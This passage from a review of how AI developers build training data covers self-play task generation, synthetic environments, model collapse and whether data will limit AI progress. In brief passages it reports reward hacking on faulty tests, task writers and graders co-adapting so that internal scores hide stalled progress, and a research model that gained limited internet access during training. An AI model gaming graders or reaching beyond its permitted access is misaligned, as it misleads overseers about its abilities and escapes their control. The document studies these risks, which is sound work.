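Researchers could test Barnett and colleagues' prediction by repeating Zeng and colleagues' experiment on a larger scale, using office software. They could train the same model on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 environments, with the same number of attempts each time, and test it on whole occupations left out of training. Different teams should build the training and test environments, so that they don't share a style. Li, Jin and colleagues' survey of the field, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), lists scaling laws for environments among the work still to be done.

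The key measure would be the share of improvement that carries over to tasks nobody built. If that share rose from around 8 percent to half as developers added environments, a modest amount of manual work could cover a large part of the economy, which would weaken Patel's case. If it leveled off after a few hundred environments, Barnett and colleagues would have to explain why adding more should help, and developers would need to plan for closer to 5 million tasks.

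Patel's claim about learning on the job needs a different test, because a model can use an unfamiliar program badly at first and still learn it quickly. Patel suggests measuring how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen. A workplace version would give a model a company's own software, with no advance training, and count the days until it worked as well as a new employee. If it took about as long as the employee did, developers would have little reason to build tasks for that software.

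## Can models build their own tasks and datasets?

When training on one kind of work barely improves a model's performance on another, developers need millions of tasks, and having models write them may be the cheapest option. In some systems, a model sets tasks for itself as it trains. In others, a language model writes many environments before training starts, or an agent does the dataset engineer's job of finding, cleaning and testing data.

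### A model that sets its own tasks

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one language model both invent coding tasks and solve them. As the proposer, the model writes a short program and an input for it. A code executor, which is software that runs programs, then produces the output. As the solver, the model sees some of this information and has to supply the rest:

- Given the program and the input, it predicts the output.
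- Given the program and the output, it finds an input that would produce that output.
- Given a few inputs with their outputs and a short description, it writes a program, which must also work on examples it hasn't seen.

The code executor also checks the tasks, rejecting programs that crash, return nothing or use packages that could damage the system. It runs each program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ, because a random result can't serve as an answer key. The researchers chose the kinds of task and wrote the instructions for both roles. They supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and the model could have started without it.

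Left alone, the proposer might fill the training run with trivial or impossible tasks. Zhao and colleagues discourage this with a learnability reward. The solver attempts each task several times, and if p is the share of attempts that pass, the proposer earns

r = 1 − p if p is between 0 and 1, and r = 0 if p is exactly 0 or 1.

The reward is 0 for a task that the solver always or never passes, and 0.5 for one it passes half the time. It is highest for the hardest tasks that the solver passes at least once, so one success in eight attempts gives 0.875, although Zhao and colleagues describe the formula as rewarding moderate difficulty.

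Random variation in the solver's results shifts the target back toward easier tasks. If the solver's true pass rate is q and it makes n attempts, the average reward is (1 − q) − (1 − q)^n. With eight attempts, the average reward is highest when q is about 26 percent. A task with a true pass rate of 2 percent earns only 0.13 on average, because all eight attempts usually fail.

Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model from Alibaba's Qwen family this way, and its combined score in coding and mathematics rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best similar model trained on human-curated data scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 mathematics problems, but it started from Qwen's general model, not its coding model. When Absolute Zero also started from the general model, it reached about 46.8, so the human-curated problems worked better. On Llama-3.1-8B, human-curated problems added 4.5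 points and self-made tasks added 3.2. Self-made tasks came close to matching human-made ones, but whether they do better depends on the starting model.

The coding model improved by 15.2 points in mathematics, which is more striking because every self-made task was about code. Two models that started from the same point and trained on 22,000 curated coding problems improved by about 4 points. Predicting what a program will do may be better practice for mathematics than writing programs.

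The "zero" in the name applies only to the RL stage, since the model had already learned from a great deal of human text and code. Gains rose with model size, from 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter coding model to 13.2 for a 14-billion-parameter one. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out a limit of this approach in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. A person who learned only by using a Python interpreter could master every detail of Python without learning what real software projects contain.

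### Planting bugs in real software

Wei and colleagues therefore start from real projects. The model gets a container holding a project's code and the software that code depends on, with no list of faults and no instructions for running tests. It explores the project, works out how to test it, and plants a bug. It also weakens the tests that would reveal the bug, as if the project's programmers had overlooked that case. Then, as the solver, the model gets the broken project and the requirements removed from the tests, and tries to repair the code.

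Software checks each bug before the solver sees it. The chosen tests must pass on the original project, and a minimum number must fail once the bug is in place. Some of those failures must disappear when the weakened tests replace the originals. The software also restores the altered files one at a time. If restoring a file fixes no failing test, that file played no part in the bug, and the software rejects the bug. To prevent cheating, it removes the project's history before the solver starts and restores the original test files before grading.

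The model still needed direction from people. When Wei and colleagues simply told it to plant bugs, it tended to make one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. They got better results by telling it to delete substantial pieces of code or undo past changes. The solver's failed repairs provided more bugs, which looked more like mistakes a programmer would make.

The researchers started with a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta. Self-play training raised its score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of software repairs. For comparison, they trained the same model in the same containers on human-written or human-curated fault descriptions and tests. The self-play model scored higher on both benchmarks throughout training, even though it trained on no fault descriptions in ordinary language. This comparison is better controlled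 than Absolute Zero's because both models had the same starting point, projects and training settings.

Wei and colleagues used a version of the learnability reward that gave −1 for an invalid bug, −0.8 for a valid bug that the solver always or never repaired, and 1 − 1.8s for any other, where s is the share of repairs that succeeded. When they rewarded every valid bug equally instead, the trained model did almost as well, which complicates the case for choosing data by how hard it is for the model. They suspect that a single noisy number gives too little information about what makes a bug hard.

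A model trained only on repairing bugs from earlier runs did worse than one that kept planting new ones. The benefit of planting new bugs may come from the changing supply of bugs, from the practice of planting them, or from both.

### Training the designer along with the solver

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers stronger evidence that environments should change with the model. In this system, the same model writes whole environments as Python programs and learns to act in them. In a word game, for example, the program picks a secret word, reports which letters in each guess are right, and ends the game after six tries.

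For each environment, the model also writes a hint that is supposed to give the key idea without the answer. The solver plays 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it, and the designer's reward includes the difference between the average scores. In one environment, the hint raised the average from 0.30 to 0.65. If the solver does equally well or equally badly either way, the difference is near zero.

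The hint addresses a weakness of the learnability reward, which would be about 0.5 for a game of calling a fair coin. No hint could improve the solver's score in that game. But the difference in score with and without the hint makes up only 40 percent of the reward that Liu and colleagues used. The other 60 percent rewards environments that the solver wins about 40 to 60 percent of the time, so a coin game could still receive more than half of the maximum.

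In the main experiment, the designer wrote 24 games at a time and replaced them every four training steps, up to 2,400 games in total. It drew on 15,000 mathematics and science documents for subject matter and on a record of earlier games that the solver had learned from. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, code and puzzles for models with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters.

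| Training environments | 4B | 8B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| Fixed set written by the same model | 39.9 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| Zeng and colleagues' 400 hand-built environments | 42.5 | 53.8 | 53.0 |
| SPADE | 44.1 | 55.5 | 58.3 |

SPADE's lead over the hand-built environments was under 2 points for the smaller models and 5.3 for the largest. The largest model gained an average of 13.2 points on the four benchmarks made up of software-generated puzzles, which resemble the training games, and 2.9 on the other four.

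With a fixed set of environments written by GPT-5.5, a stronger model, the largest model reached only 53.0. Adapting the environments may therefore matter more than having a stronger model write them, although the GPT-5.5 set also lacked the record of earlier games. SPADE needed both that record and the documents. It scored 53.2 without the record and 53.5 without the documents, and removing the documents also made it begin to produce near-copies of the same game.

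The form of the reward mattered less. Liu and colleagues also tried rewarding the designer for environments where the solver's success differed from its recent average, which takes less computing because it doesn't require replaying games with hints. That version reached 55.9 and achieved about 70 percent of the full gain.

Liu and colleagues used the same method to write simulated software tools, with several user requests per environment. The largest model's score rose from 62.0 to 75.9 on a test of multi-step tool use, but they did not compare the simulated tools with hand-built ones.

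### Environments written in bulk

A developer can also write all the environments in advance. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, built a pipeline called Agent World Model that turned a list of 100 popular website domains into 1,000 imitation online services, such as shops and travel sites. GPT-5 first described the services, and filters removed near-copies and those that didn't need a database. It then built each service in stages:

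1. It writes ten tasks that a user might want done.
2. It designs a database that can support those tasks and fills it with sample records.
3. It writes the tools through which an agent can read and change the database.
4. For each task, it writes code that compares the database before and after an attempt.

When the generated code fails to run, the pipeline sends the error message to GPT-5 for correction, up to five times. The average service had 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code. Wang and colleagues put the cost at $57.09 per 100 samples, or about 57 cents per service if each sample is one service.

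A language model makes the final decision on whether an attempt succeeded, using the transcript and the results of the database comparison. If the task was to refund an order, for example, the comparison can show whether the refund was recorded, and the transcript can show whether a failure came from the agent or from faulty software. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with both checks scored 65.9 on BFCLv3, a test of calling software tools. It scored 60.0 when trained with the database code alone and 55.5 when trained with the language model's judgment alone.

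Wang and colleagues trained on only 526 of the services because they had limited computing. The table shows the same 8-billion-parameter model after different kinds of training. It includes results on BFCLv3, τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, and MCP-Universe, which uses real online services.

| Training environments | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8 | 26.4 | 6.7 |
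| GPT-5 making up each tool's response | 52.5 | 31.3 | 6.1 |
| EnvScaler, another synthetic set | 36.8 | 39.4 | 5.6 |
| Agent World Model | 65.9 | 33.5 | 11.2 |

Agent World Model was the only one of the three that helped on every test. But most of its gain on BFCLv3 came from easy tasks. The score rose by 26.7 points on the tasks needing the fewest tool calls and by 1.1 on those needing the most. The agent still failed almost nine in ten tasks on real services. All the comparisons are with other machine-made environments, so they don't show whether a few good environments built by people would have done better.

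The number of environments mattered too. A 4-billion-parameter model became much worse after training on ten services, but improved with 100 and improved further with 526. This fits Zeng and colleagues' finding that variety helps. It also suggests that cheap environments have an advantage over expensive ones, because a developer can afford more of them.

Agent World Model uses no information about the model that will train on its output, so it is automatic but passive. *Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also writes in bulk, but actively. It starts with 100 existing tasks for agents that type commands into a terminal, and measures how often the current model passes each one. A selection program then picks the change to a task that it predicts will bring the pass rate closest to 50 percent. The new version can be harder, easier or about as hard, and can stay with the same skills or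 move to neighboring ones.

For example, one task required the agent to set up and monitor a live logging service, and it never succeeded. In the new version, the agent gets a fixed set of log files and has to find repeated restarts and recent errors. A language model rewrites the instruction, files, reference solution, tests and container together. Software accepts the result only if the reference solution passes the tests.

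A 35-billion-parameter model trained on 100 of these environments improved from 40.0 to 49.2 percent on a set of terminal tasks. The best method that rewrote every task in the same way reached 46.8 percent, so adjusting the tasks to the current model accounted for 2.4 of the 9.2 points. Wu and colleagues report no training run on the original 100 tasks, so it is unclear how much the rewriting added.

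### What 43 cents leaves out

Wu and colleagues counted between 2.27 and 2.88 million tokens per 100 accepted environments, depending on the method. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, each environment would cost about $0.34 to $0.43. The 2.88 million count, for Envs-FORGE itself, may be too high, since the prompt and output tokens listed for it add up to only 2.48 million. About three quarters of the tokens are in prompts, which usually cost less than output, so the actual cost could be well below these estimates.

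This cost covers only writing the environment, not the attempts that measure the current model's pass rate, building and running containers, or the graphics processors used for training. At the same price per token, eight attempts of 20,000 tokens each would cost $2.40, more than five times as much as writing the environment.

The original tasks could cost far more. Each one produced a single new environment, so buying them at the usual price for human-made tasks would add $200 to $2,000 to the cost of each environment. If each original produced 100 good environments, it would add only $2 to $20 to each. Rewriting is cheap for a developer that already owns suitable tasks or can get many useful versions from each one.

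### Agents that do the dataset engineer's work

A dataset engineer also reads the data, works out what is wrong with it and changes the method. *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) gives this work to a main agent that directs several other language models. A challenger reads a document and writes a question with a scoring guide. A weak solver and a strong solver each answer the question several times, and a judge scores their answers. If the question isn't useful, the main agent sends the challenger a description of the problem, and the challenger writes another question.

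For questions about computer science papers, the agent accepted a question only if the strong solver averaged at least 65 percent, the weak solver averaged below 50 percent, and the gap was at least 20 points. The strong solver serves much the same purpose as the hints in SPADE, because its success shows that the question can be answered. Questions written from a single prompt were too easy, with the weak solver averaging 68 percent and the strong one 70 percent. The agent needed 6.6 rounds on average to find an acceptable question, and on the accepted questions the weak solver averaged 46 percent and the strong one 77 percent.

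The legal questions, by contrast, were too hard. The weak solver averaged only 16 percent and often scored zero on most attempts, so there was little difference between attempts for RL to learn from. Here the judge decided what to accept without fixed limits, and repeated revisions made the questions easier, raising the weak solver's average to 28 percent. A rule that always required harder questions would have made this dataset worse.

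Kulikov and colleagues then trained the weak solver, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, on equal numbers of questions from each method.

| Test | Before training | Single-prompt questions | Autodata questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, harder set | 36.6 | 50.0 | 63.2 |
| Legal reasoning (PRBench) | 28.0 | 37.7 | 44.1 |
| Mathematics and physics (Principia) | 50.4 | 51.1 | 51.5 |

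The legal result is the most convincing because PRBench is an outside benchmark with scoring guides written by experts. The small model beat the strong solver, which is about 100 times as large and scored 40.4 without extra training. By contrast, Autodata produced the harder computer science test, and the same language model judged both the training questions and the test answers. In mathematics and physics, the advantage over simpler synthetic questions was less than half a point. None of these tests included training questions written by people.

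The researchers also had an agent rewrite the instructions that Autodata's models follow. The share of questions that met a similar set of limits rose from 62 to 80 percent. This share measures how reliably the system produced acceptable questions, not how much a model learned from them.

In *DataMaster*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent find data instead of writing it. The agent can't change the training method, so it can improve the model only by changing the data. In a search step, it looks for published datasets and records their format, size and relevance. In a build step, it picks from the datasets found so far, cleans and combines them, trains the model and records the score. It can go back to an earlier mixture and try a different change, and it spends most of its time on approaches that have scored well. Olmo 3's developers did similar tests by hand when they chose data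 for midtraining.

Du and colleagues tested DataMaster on PostTrainBench, which gives an agent a base model and limited time to teach it a skill. With 12 hours for each of seven tests, DataMaster raised the average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 8.5 to 31.2 percent. The best other automated system reached 19.1 percent. The official version of the model, which Qwen's own developers had post-trained, scored 46.9 percent, so DataMaster closed about 59 percent of the gap between the base model and the official version.

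DataMaster beat the official version only on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, by 31.0 percent to 30.4. The difference is too small to mean much on a test of a few hundred questions, where guessing scores 25 percent. DataMaster nearly matched the official version on health questions, scoring 34.9 percent to 35.8, but was far behind on school mathematics, scoring 49.4 percent to 87.0. It could also concentrate on one test at a time, while the official version is a general assistant.

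An agent that searches the web could find the test questions, so the system blocks pages about the benchmarks and removes exact copies of test items. The researchers compared 7,479 training examples with the GPQA questions and found no copies or near-copies.

In a separate test on data science competitions, the share of entries good enough for a medal rose from 36 to 68 percent. Search steps cost about 2 cents each in model fees and build steps about 6 cents, so all 981 steps cost around $35. But a build step took 51 minutes on average, including training. A similar search for a large language model would need much more computing unless it used small trial models, whose results can be misleading.

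### How much human work remains

Models have done best at building data where a program can check the answers. The systems that beat human-made data did so on code and puzzles, where environments or tests could score every attempt. Autodata's legal questions show that a language model can sometimes replace such a program, but the evidence is only of an advantage over simpler machine-made questions.

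Even a perfect automatic check shows only that a task is consistent and possible. The task may still be something nobody needs, or its instruction, solution and tests may all contain the same mistake, which only someone who knows the work would notice.

The human-made data in these comparisons was also not the best a developer could buy. Absolute Zero was compared with existing problem collections, and SPADE with environments that researchers had built for an earlier study. None of the data came from experts paid $1,000 per task to look for the current model's weaknesses. For $100,000, a developer could buy 100 such tasks or have a model write more than 230,000 environments at 43 cents each. Training identical models on the two sets with equal compute would be a much better test of whether models can replace the experts.

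It is also unclear how much some of these methods would help the strongest models. GPT-5 wrote the services that trained much smaller models in Agent World Model, and Autodata used a strong solver to find questions for a weak one, so some of the gain may come from transferring a stronger model's knowledge. A company training the most capable model has no stronger one to use, although Kulikov and colleagues suggest that the same model could fill both roles if it had more computing time or extra information when acting as the strong solver. Self-play avoids this problem, and its gains grew with model size in Absolute Zero and SPADE, but the largest model in those experiments had 30 billion parameters.

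The generated tasks also depend on people's work. Self-play SWE-RL needs real projects, most of SPADE's advantage disappears without human documents, and DataMaster searches for datasets that others have published. Models can turn this material into far more training tasks than its authors intended, which could greatly reduce how much developers have to commission. The savings should be largest in software and science, where a lot of source material is public. Where the records are private, as in insurance, a developer would still have to obtain or commission realistic examples before a model could produce more. Kulikov and colleagues argue that data has too much influence on a model's abilities and safety to remove people from the process, and they plan to have people and agents build datasets together.

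## What goes wrong when a model shapes its own data

When a model chooses or writes its own training data, its current mistakes influence what it learns next, and it can keep repeating them. Most known remedies add something the model didn't produce, such as human-written text, a program that checks answers, or a person who inspects a sample.

### Getting stuck on the first good option

In the bootstrap problem, a model retrains on data that its own choices produced and so amplifies any bias it started with. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a virtual assistant that learns to shop on the web and finds good deals on Amazon. As it visits Amazon more often, more of its new training data comes from Amazon's pages, so it gets better at using the site and visits it even more. Eventually it visits no other shops, even if some are much cheaper.

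A little bad luck can start the process. Suppose an order that costs $50 on Amazon costs $45 on average at a second shop, but the assistant's first two orders from the second shop happened to cost $55 each. If the assistant always picks the shop it expects to be cheaper, it will never go back to the second shop. All its new data will come from Amazon, where its prediction of $50 is right on average, so it can't learn from that data that it is overpaying by about $5 an order.

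Researchers study such loops under the name performative prediction, meaning prediction that changes the data a model later sees. Learning stops when the model's parameters, θ*, satisfy

θ* = argmin_θ E[L(Z, θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ*).

D(θ*) is the data that a model with parameters θ* collects, Z is one item of that data, and L is the model's error on it. When the condition holds, θ* already gives the lowest average error on the data the model collects. Retraining therefore returns the same parameters, the model makes the same choices, and the next batch of data resembles the last. Training compares different values of θ only on data from D(θ*), so it doesn't account for what a different assistant would have found at the cheaper shop.

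Active collection breaks the loop by seeking data the model handles badly. Once training corrects one weakness, the collector moves on to another, so the data keeps changing as long as the collector can find weaknesses. The shopping assistant could do this by subtracting the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, from each shop's expected price. If order prices have a standard deviation of $10, two orders leave a standard error of $10/√2, or about $7. The second shop then counts as $48, while Amazon still counts as about $50 because the assistant has ordered there so often that little uncertainty remains. The assistant therefore tries the second shop again, and further orders move its estimate of that shop's price toward the true $45.

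This rule works only for shops the assistant already knows about. Once it has learned the prices at both, learning stops again, so Jiang and colleagues want the system to keep looking for new sites as well.

Exploration will send some trial orders to shops that really are worse. Exploring is more expensive for a lender. It never learns whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid, and the direct way to find out is to lend to some of them and accept the losses.

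People are needed mostly to notice what is missing. An overpriced order looks like a success in the logs unless someone checks prices elsewhere. At five minutes per order, staff could check 1,000 orders in about 83 hours, which is a small amount of work, but they would check only the shops they thought of. Jiang and colleagues warn that when people direct data collection, their biases can affect it too.

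### Losing rare cases

A series of models can also lose knowledge that the first one had. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as a decline in performance as successive generations of models train on more and more AI-generated data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) traces the concern to 2024 work by Shumailov and colleagues, who found that models trained on their predecessors' output got progressively worse.

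Rare cases can disappear through chance alone. Suppose a phrase appears once in every 1,000 sentences, and each model trains on 1,000 sentences written by the model before it. Even if every model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly, the chance that the phrase is missing from the next 1,000 sentences is

(1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 37%.

Once the phrase is gone, no later model can learn it. After ten generations, about 84 percent of such phrases will have disappeared, and the rest will be more common than they were in the original text.

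*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves a related result for data that follows a bell curve in many dimensions. If developers replace all the real data in every generation, the expected distance from the original distribution after T generations is at least

1 − exp(−T²d / (128πn)),

where d is the effective number of dimensions and n is the smallest number of samples in any generation. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap at all. With 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 samples, the minimum is only 0.02 after 10 generations but 0.92 after 100. Real language is far more complicated than a bell curve, so these figures show how damage can accelerate but can't predict when a language model would fail.

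The standard remedy is to keep real data and add synthetic data to it. In the rare-phrase example, a developer could keep the original 1,000 sentences and add 1,000 synthetic ones in each generation. After ten generations, the phrase would still appear at least once in 11,000 sentences. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) cites studies in which even a small reserve of real data stabilized training, and its own experiments also showed a stabilizing effect. It also lists other remedies, such as filtering a model's output by human preference and keeping only output that passes a verifier.

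Two 2026 papers seem to disagree about how serious model collapse is. *The Deterministic Horizon* argues that even 1 percent real data makes a difference, while *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* counts a model as collapsed if it does significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. By that definition, a model can collapse and then never get any worse. It is easier to avoid a continuing decline than to make synthetic data as good as real data.

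Nobody has established exactly how much human data is enough. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, point out that the minimum share from earlier work can become meaningless when a model chooses among very many possible outputs. They derived guarantees using a distance measure designed for probabilities, and found that the required share differs from what the earlier work implied.

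The share of human data matters because only some of that data is free. Text from old crawls costs almost nothing to keep, but it doesn't cover new products, laws or slang. If the same idea applied to RL tasks, and 1 percent of a million tasks had to be human-made, a developer would need 10,000 human-made tasks. At $1,000 each, they would cost $10 million. If the required share were 10 percent, they would cost $100 million. But the theory is about models that imitate text, so RL with a reliable grader may need a smaller share.

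Passive collection has this problem too, since the web now contains a lot of AI-written text. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that each of the remedies it reviews requires a developer to control the training loop, know which model produced the text, or have labels. A developer filtering a new crawl may have none of these. It can mark its own model's output as synthetic, but it can't easily identify AI-written text on other people's sites.

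An average score can hide a decline in particular skills. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of school mathematics problems before and after training on accumulated synthetic data. The results suggested that synthetic data can strengthen skills the model already has while weakening those it has barely learned. The paper recommends measuring skills separately, then making more varied data if the problem is repetition and targeted data if the model has a specific weakness. Using active collection to repair a model in this way requires tests for each skill, and someone has to decide which skills to include.

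### Wrong answers that pass

Mixing in human text helps little if the grader marks wrong answers as right. Some self-play systems have no answer key and accept whatever answer the solver gives most often. Suppose a task asks for the price of a $100 coat after a 20 percent rise and then a 20 percent cut. The right answer is $96, but a model that treats the two changes as canceling out will answer $100. If six of its eight attempts give $100 and the other two give $96, a majority vote passes the six wrong answers. GRPO then gives each wrong answer an advantage of +0.58 and each right answer −1.73, so training makes the right answer rarer, and the next vote will probably favor $100 even more.

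A second model can catch the first model's errors only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a task writer and a checker each get the answer wrong on 10 percent of tasks. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on just 1 percent of tasks, and a faulty task passes only when they also choose the same wrong answer. If they are copies of one model with the same misconceptions, all the faulty tasks can pass, which is 10 percent of the total.

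Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn that correlated errors become a greater risk as feedback depends less on independent evidence. They also describe how task writers, solvers and graders can adapt to one another while performance on independent tests stalls or falls. Developers who watch only the system's internal scores could mistake this adaptation for progress. Yang and colleagues therefore propose separately evaluating the model's ability, the accuracy of its feedback and the quality of its tasks.

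Running code can provide independent evidence, but how a system uses that evidence matters. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) tested seven configurations of a self-play system on each of two tasks. One task was to predict the output of a Python program, and the other used a simple language with 15 operations. The configurations differed in how they rewarded the task writer and the solver, and in whether a gate checked each newly written task by running it before admitting it to training. Removing the gate caused irreversible collapse whatever the rewards, and the second task ruled out quirks of Python as the cause.

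Oddly, giving the task writer access to the true answers in these experiments made collapse faster if the solver's reward still came from its own judgment. This may be because the writer gets better at finding tasks the solver answers wrongly, and the solver then learns to repeat those answers more consistently. Adding a reliable check to only one part of a system can therefore make the whole worse. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes collapse as the default when either the gate or the link between reward and reality fails.

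Even an independent grader can accept bad answers, and training then reinforces them. Reward hacking affects human-made tasks too, but a model that writes its own tasks can repeat one faulty test thousands of times before anyone reads it.

*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) describes a more careful way to screen data that a model writes. The model writes an optimization problem in three forms: a mathematical formulation, a program and a story in ordinary language. After the system verifies the problem, the solver sees only the story and has to reconstruct the formulation and a working program. The solver attempts each problem eight times, and the system removes problems that the solver always or never solves. During training, the system then samples easy, medium and hard problems with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

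The filter for unsolved problems should remove many stories that leave out a necessary number, because no attempt is likely to recover the intended answer. The method works because people have already built software that solves optimization problems, so it wouldn't carry over easily to a task such as writing a condolence letter.

### Self-play that stops producing new lessons

A system can run out of useful tasks even when every answer is correct. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) studied this in R-Zero, which judges tasks by how consistently the solver answers them. In experiments with models of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, it found that task variety stagnated early in training, at about the point where earlier work had seen the solver stop improving. The task writer had settled on a few templates that reliably produced errors or disagreement.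 Its questions differed only superficially, like math problems about trains that change the cities and speeds.

Model size affects how soon self-play stops helping. *Tool-R0* (2026), which trained agents to use software tools, found that weaker models often stopped improving within a few rounds of self-play, while more capable models improved more slowly but for longer. This is encouraging for developers of large models, though it doesn't show that the models would keep improving indefinitely.

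Stalling is harder to detect in fields without a clear right answer. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) argues that a task-writing model without external correction will favor clean, familiar tasks and neglect rare, demanding ones, such as those involving subtle metaphors. Without a measure of success, there is also no way to tell whether a task is too easy or too hard.

Developers can easily add variety by giving the task writer new documents or rejecting near-copies of earlier tasks. Finding faults takes more human work, but inspecting a random sample makes it manageable. If 1 percent of tasks were faulty, a random sample of 300 would contain no faults only about 5 percent of the time (0.99^300). An expert who checks such a sample and finds no faults can therefore be fairly confident that the fault rate is below 1 percent.

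Having an expert check a sample of 300 tasks, at an hour per task and $75 an hour, costs $22,500, whether the system has produced ten thousand tasks or ten million. Repeating the check after each of 15 rounds of self-play costs about $340,000. This is far less than commissioning all the tasks, but the expert has to recognize the faults, and if the sample contains any, the faulty tasks outside it still have to be found.

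### Collecting from the live web

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. That November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explained that the company's frontier training now runs without live internet access. The models use a stored copy of the web instead. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that this will continue until the company has stronger security.

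When a model directs its own data collection, a saved copy of the web has the same limits as any other fixed dataset. A saved shop page also can't process an order, so a model learning to shop still needs a working copy of the site, which someone has to build.

A developer could let the model direct collection between rounds of training. The model would list sites or subjects to collect, staff would approve the list, and an ordinary crawler would fetch the pages. Approving whole sites instead of individual pages would save staff time, but every new source would still need a person's approval.

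## Will data limit capability gains?

Published text is finite, hand-built tasks cost money, and a model that writes its own data can reinforce its own mistakes. AI could still improve quickly if developers learned to get more out of the data they have, or if AI systems invented better ways to learn. In *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in detail that this will happen. The group expects data shortages to slow progress but not to stop it from speeding up.

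### Three kinds of shortage

Forethought separates data shortages into quantity, quality and coverage. Quantity means more data of the kinds developers already have, such as extra Wikipedia articles or coding tasks of the same difficulty. Quality means better examples of the same skills, such as an expert's step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems. Coverage means data on skills missing from the existing data. A developer with thousands of finished financial models, for example, may have no record of how an analyst builds one in Excel.

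Forethought also divides the coming years into three phases. In the first, companies keep scaling up training until AI matches people at AI research. In the second, which Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion, automated AI researchers in a data center improve AI software very rapidly on roughly the same amount of hardware. In the third, companies deploy the resulting AI across the economy, where it learns thousands of specific jobs.

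| Phase | Quantity | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Already reduces the gains from larger pretraining runs | Already reduces the gains from larger pretraining runs | May require data on many kinds of research work |
| Rapid software progress | Not a significant limit | Harder to improve above the level of human experts | New techniques make human-written data less useful |
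| Wide deployment | – | – | A short delay, if AI can learn a job from as little data as a person needs |

Forethought is least confident about the current phase, and says that a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research. Companies have plenty of code to train on but much less data showing research judgment, such as choosing which of ten experiments to run. If training on purpose-built tasks continues to transfer poorly to other tasks, a company may have to record its researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of their work.

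The optimism therefore applies mainly to the period after AIs become as productive at research as humans. Forethought defines that point as when a company would make about as much progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. A reader could accept the rest of the argument and still expect that point to be a long way off.

### Software progress without more data

Forethought doesn't expect the quantity of data to matter much in the second phase, because forecasts of rapid software progress extrapolate gains in efficiency, which let developers reach the same capability with less compute and less data. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Researchers can also reuse the same text and tasks in every experiment, so running more experiments doesn't require more data.

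Some inventions, however, help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines a model design that makes small runs 1.1 times as efficient but makes runs that are 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. AI researchers with a fixed amount of hardware would miss much of that benefit. Davidson thinks this would slow progress only slightly, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. Forethought classifies the problem as a shortage of compute, though larger runs usually also need more data.

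Quality is a bigger concern. Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data developers can easily get from experts or their work. Filtering removes data far below the ceiling, and hiring specialists adds data close to it. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers around $150 an hour to build financial models as training data. Once AI is better than the bankers at this work, it will learn little more from their spreadsheets.

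To go further, AI has to construct better data than any person has produced. A model could spend an hour on a problem it usually gets wrong when given a minute, then train on the improved answer. People can also set tasks that they can't do but can check. For example, an engineer who can't make a program run ten times faster can still measure how fast a model's version runs.

Both methods need a reliable way to tell a better answer from a worse one. This gets harder when both answers are better than anything the judges could have written. Forethought expects a one-time slowdown when data quality passes the ceiling. It adds that data is already close to the ceiling in many areas, so if software progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

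### Techniques with nothing written about them

The other obstacle is what Forethought calls the "paradigm tax". Language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. They learned about the transformer, the design behind most of them, mainly from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs, and very little from the paper that introduced it. If AI systems doing research replace the transformer with a new design, no such body of writing will exist for it. These systems could then be worse than people at using the techniques they invented, even if they match people at using older ones.

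AI could write the missing tutorials itself. A million documents of 2,000 tokens each would cost $30,000 to generate at $15 per million tokens. Making them accurate would be harder, because any error in the model's account of a technique would recur throughout the documents. The model would have to run experiments to establish how the technique behaves in different settings, and those experiments would compete for computing power with the rest of its research.

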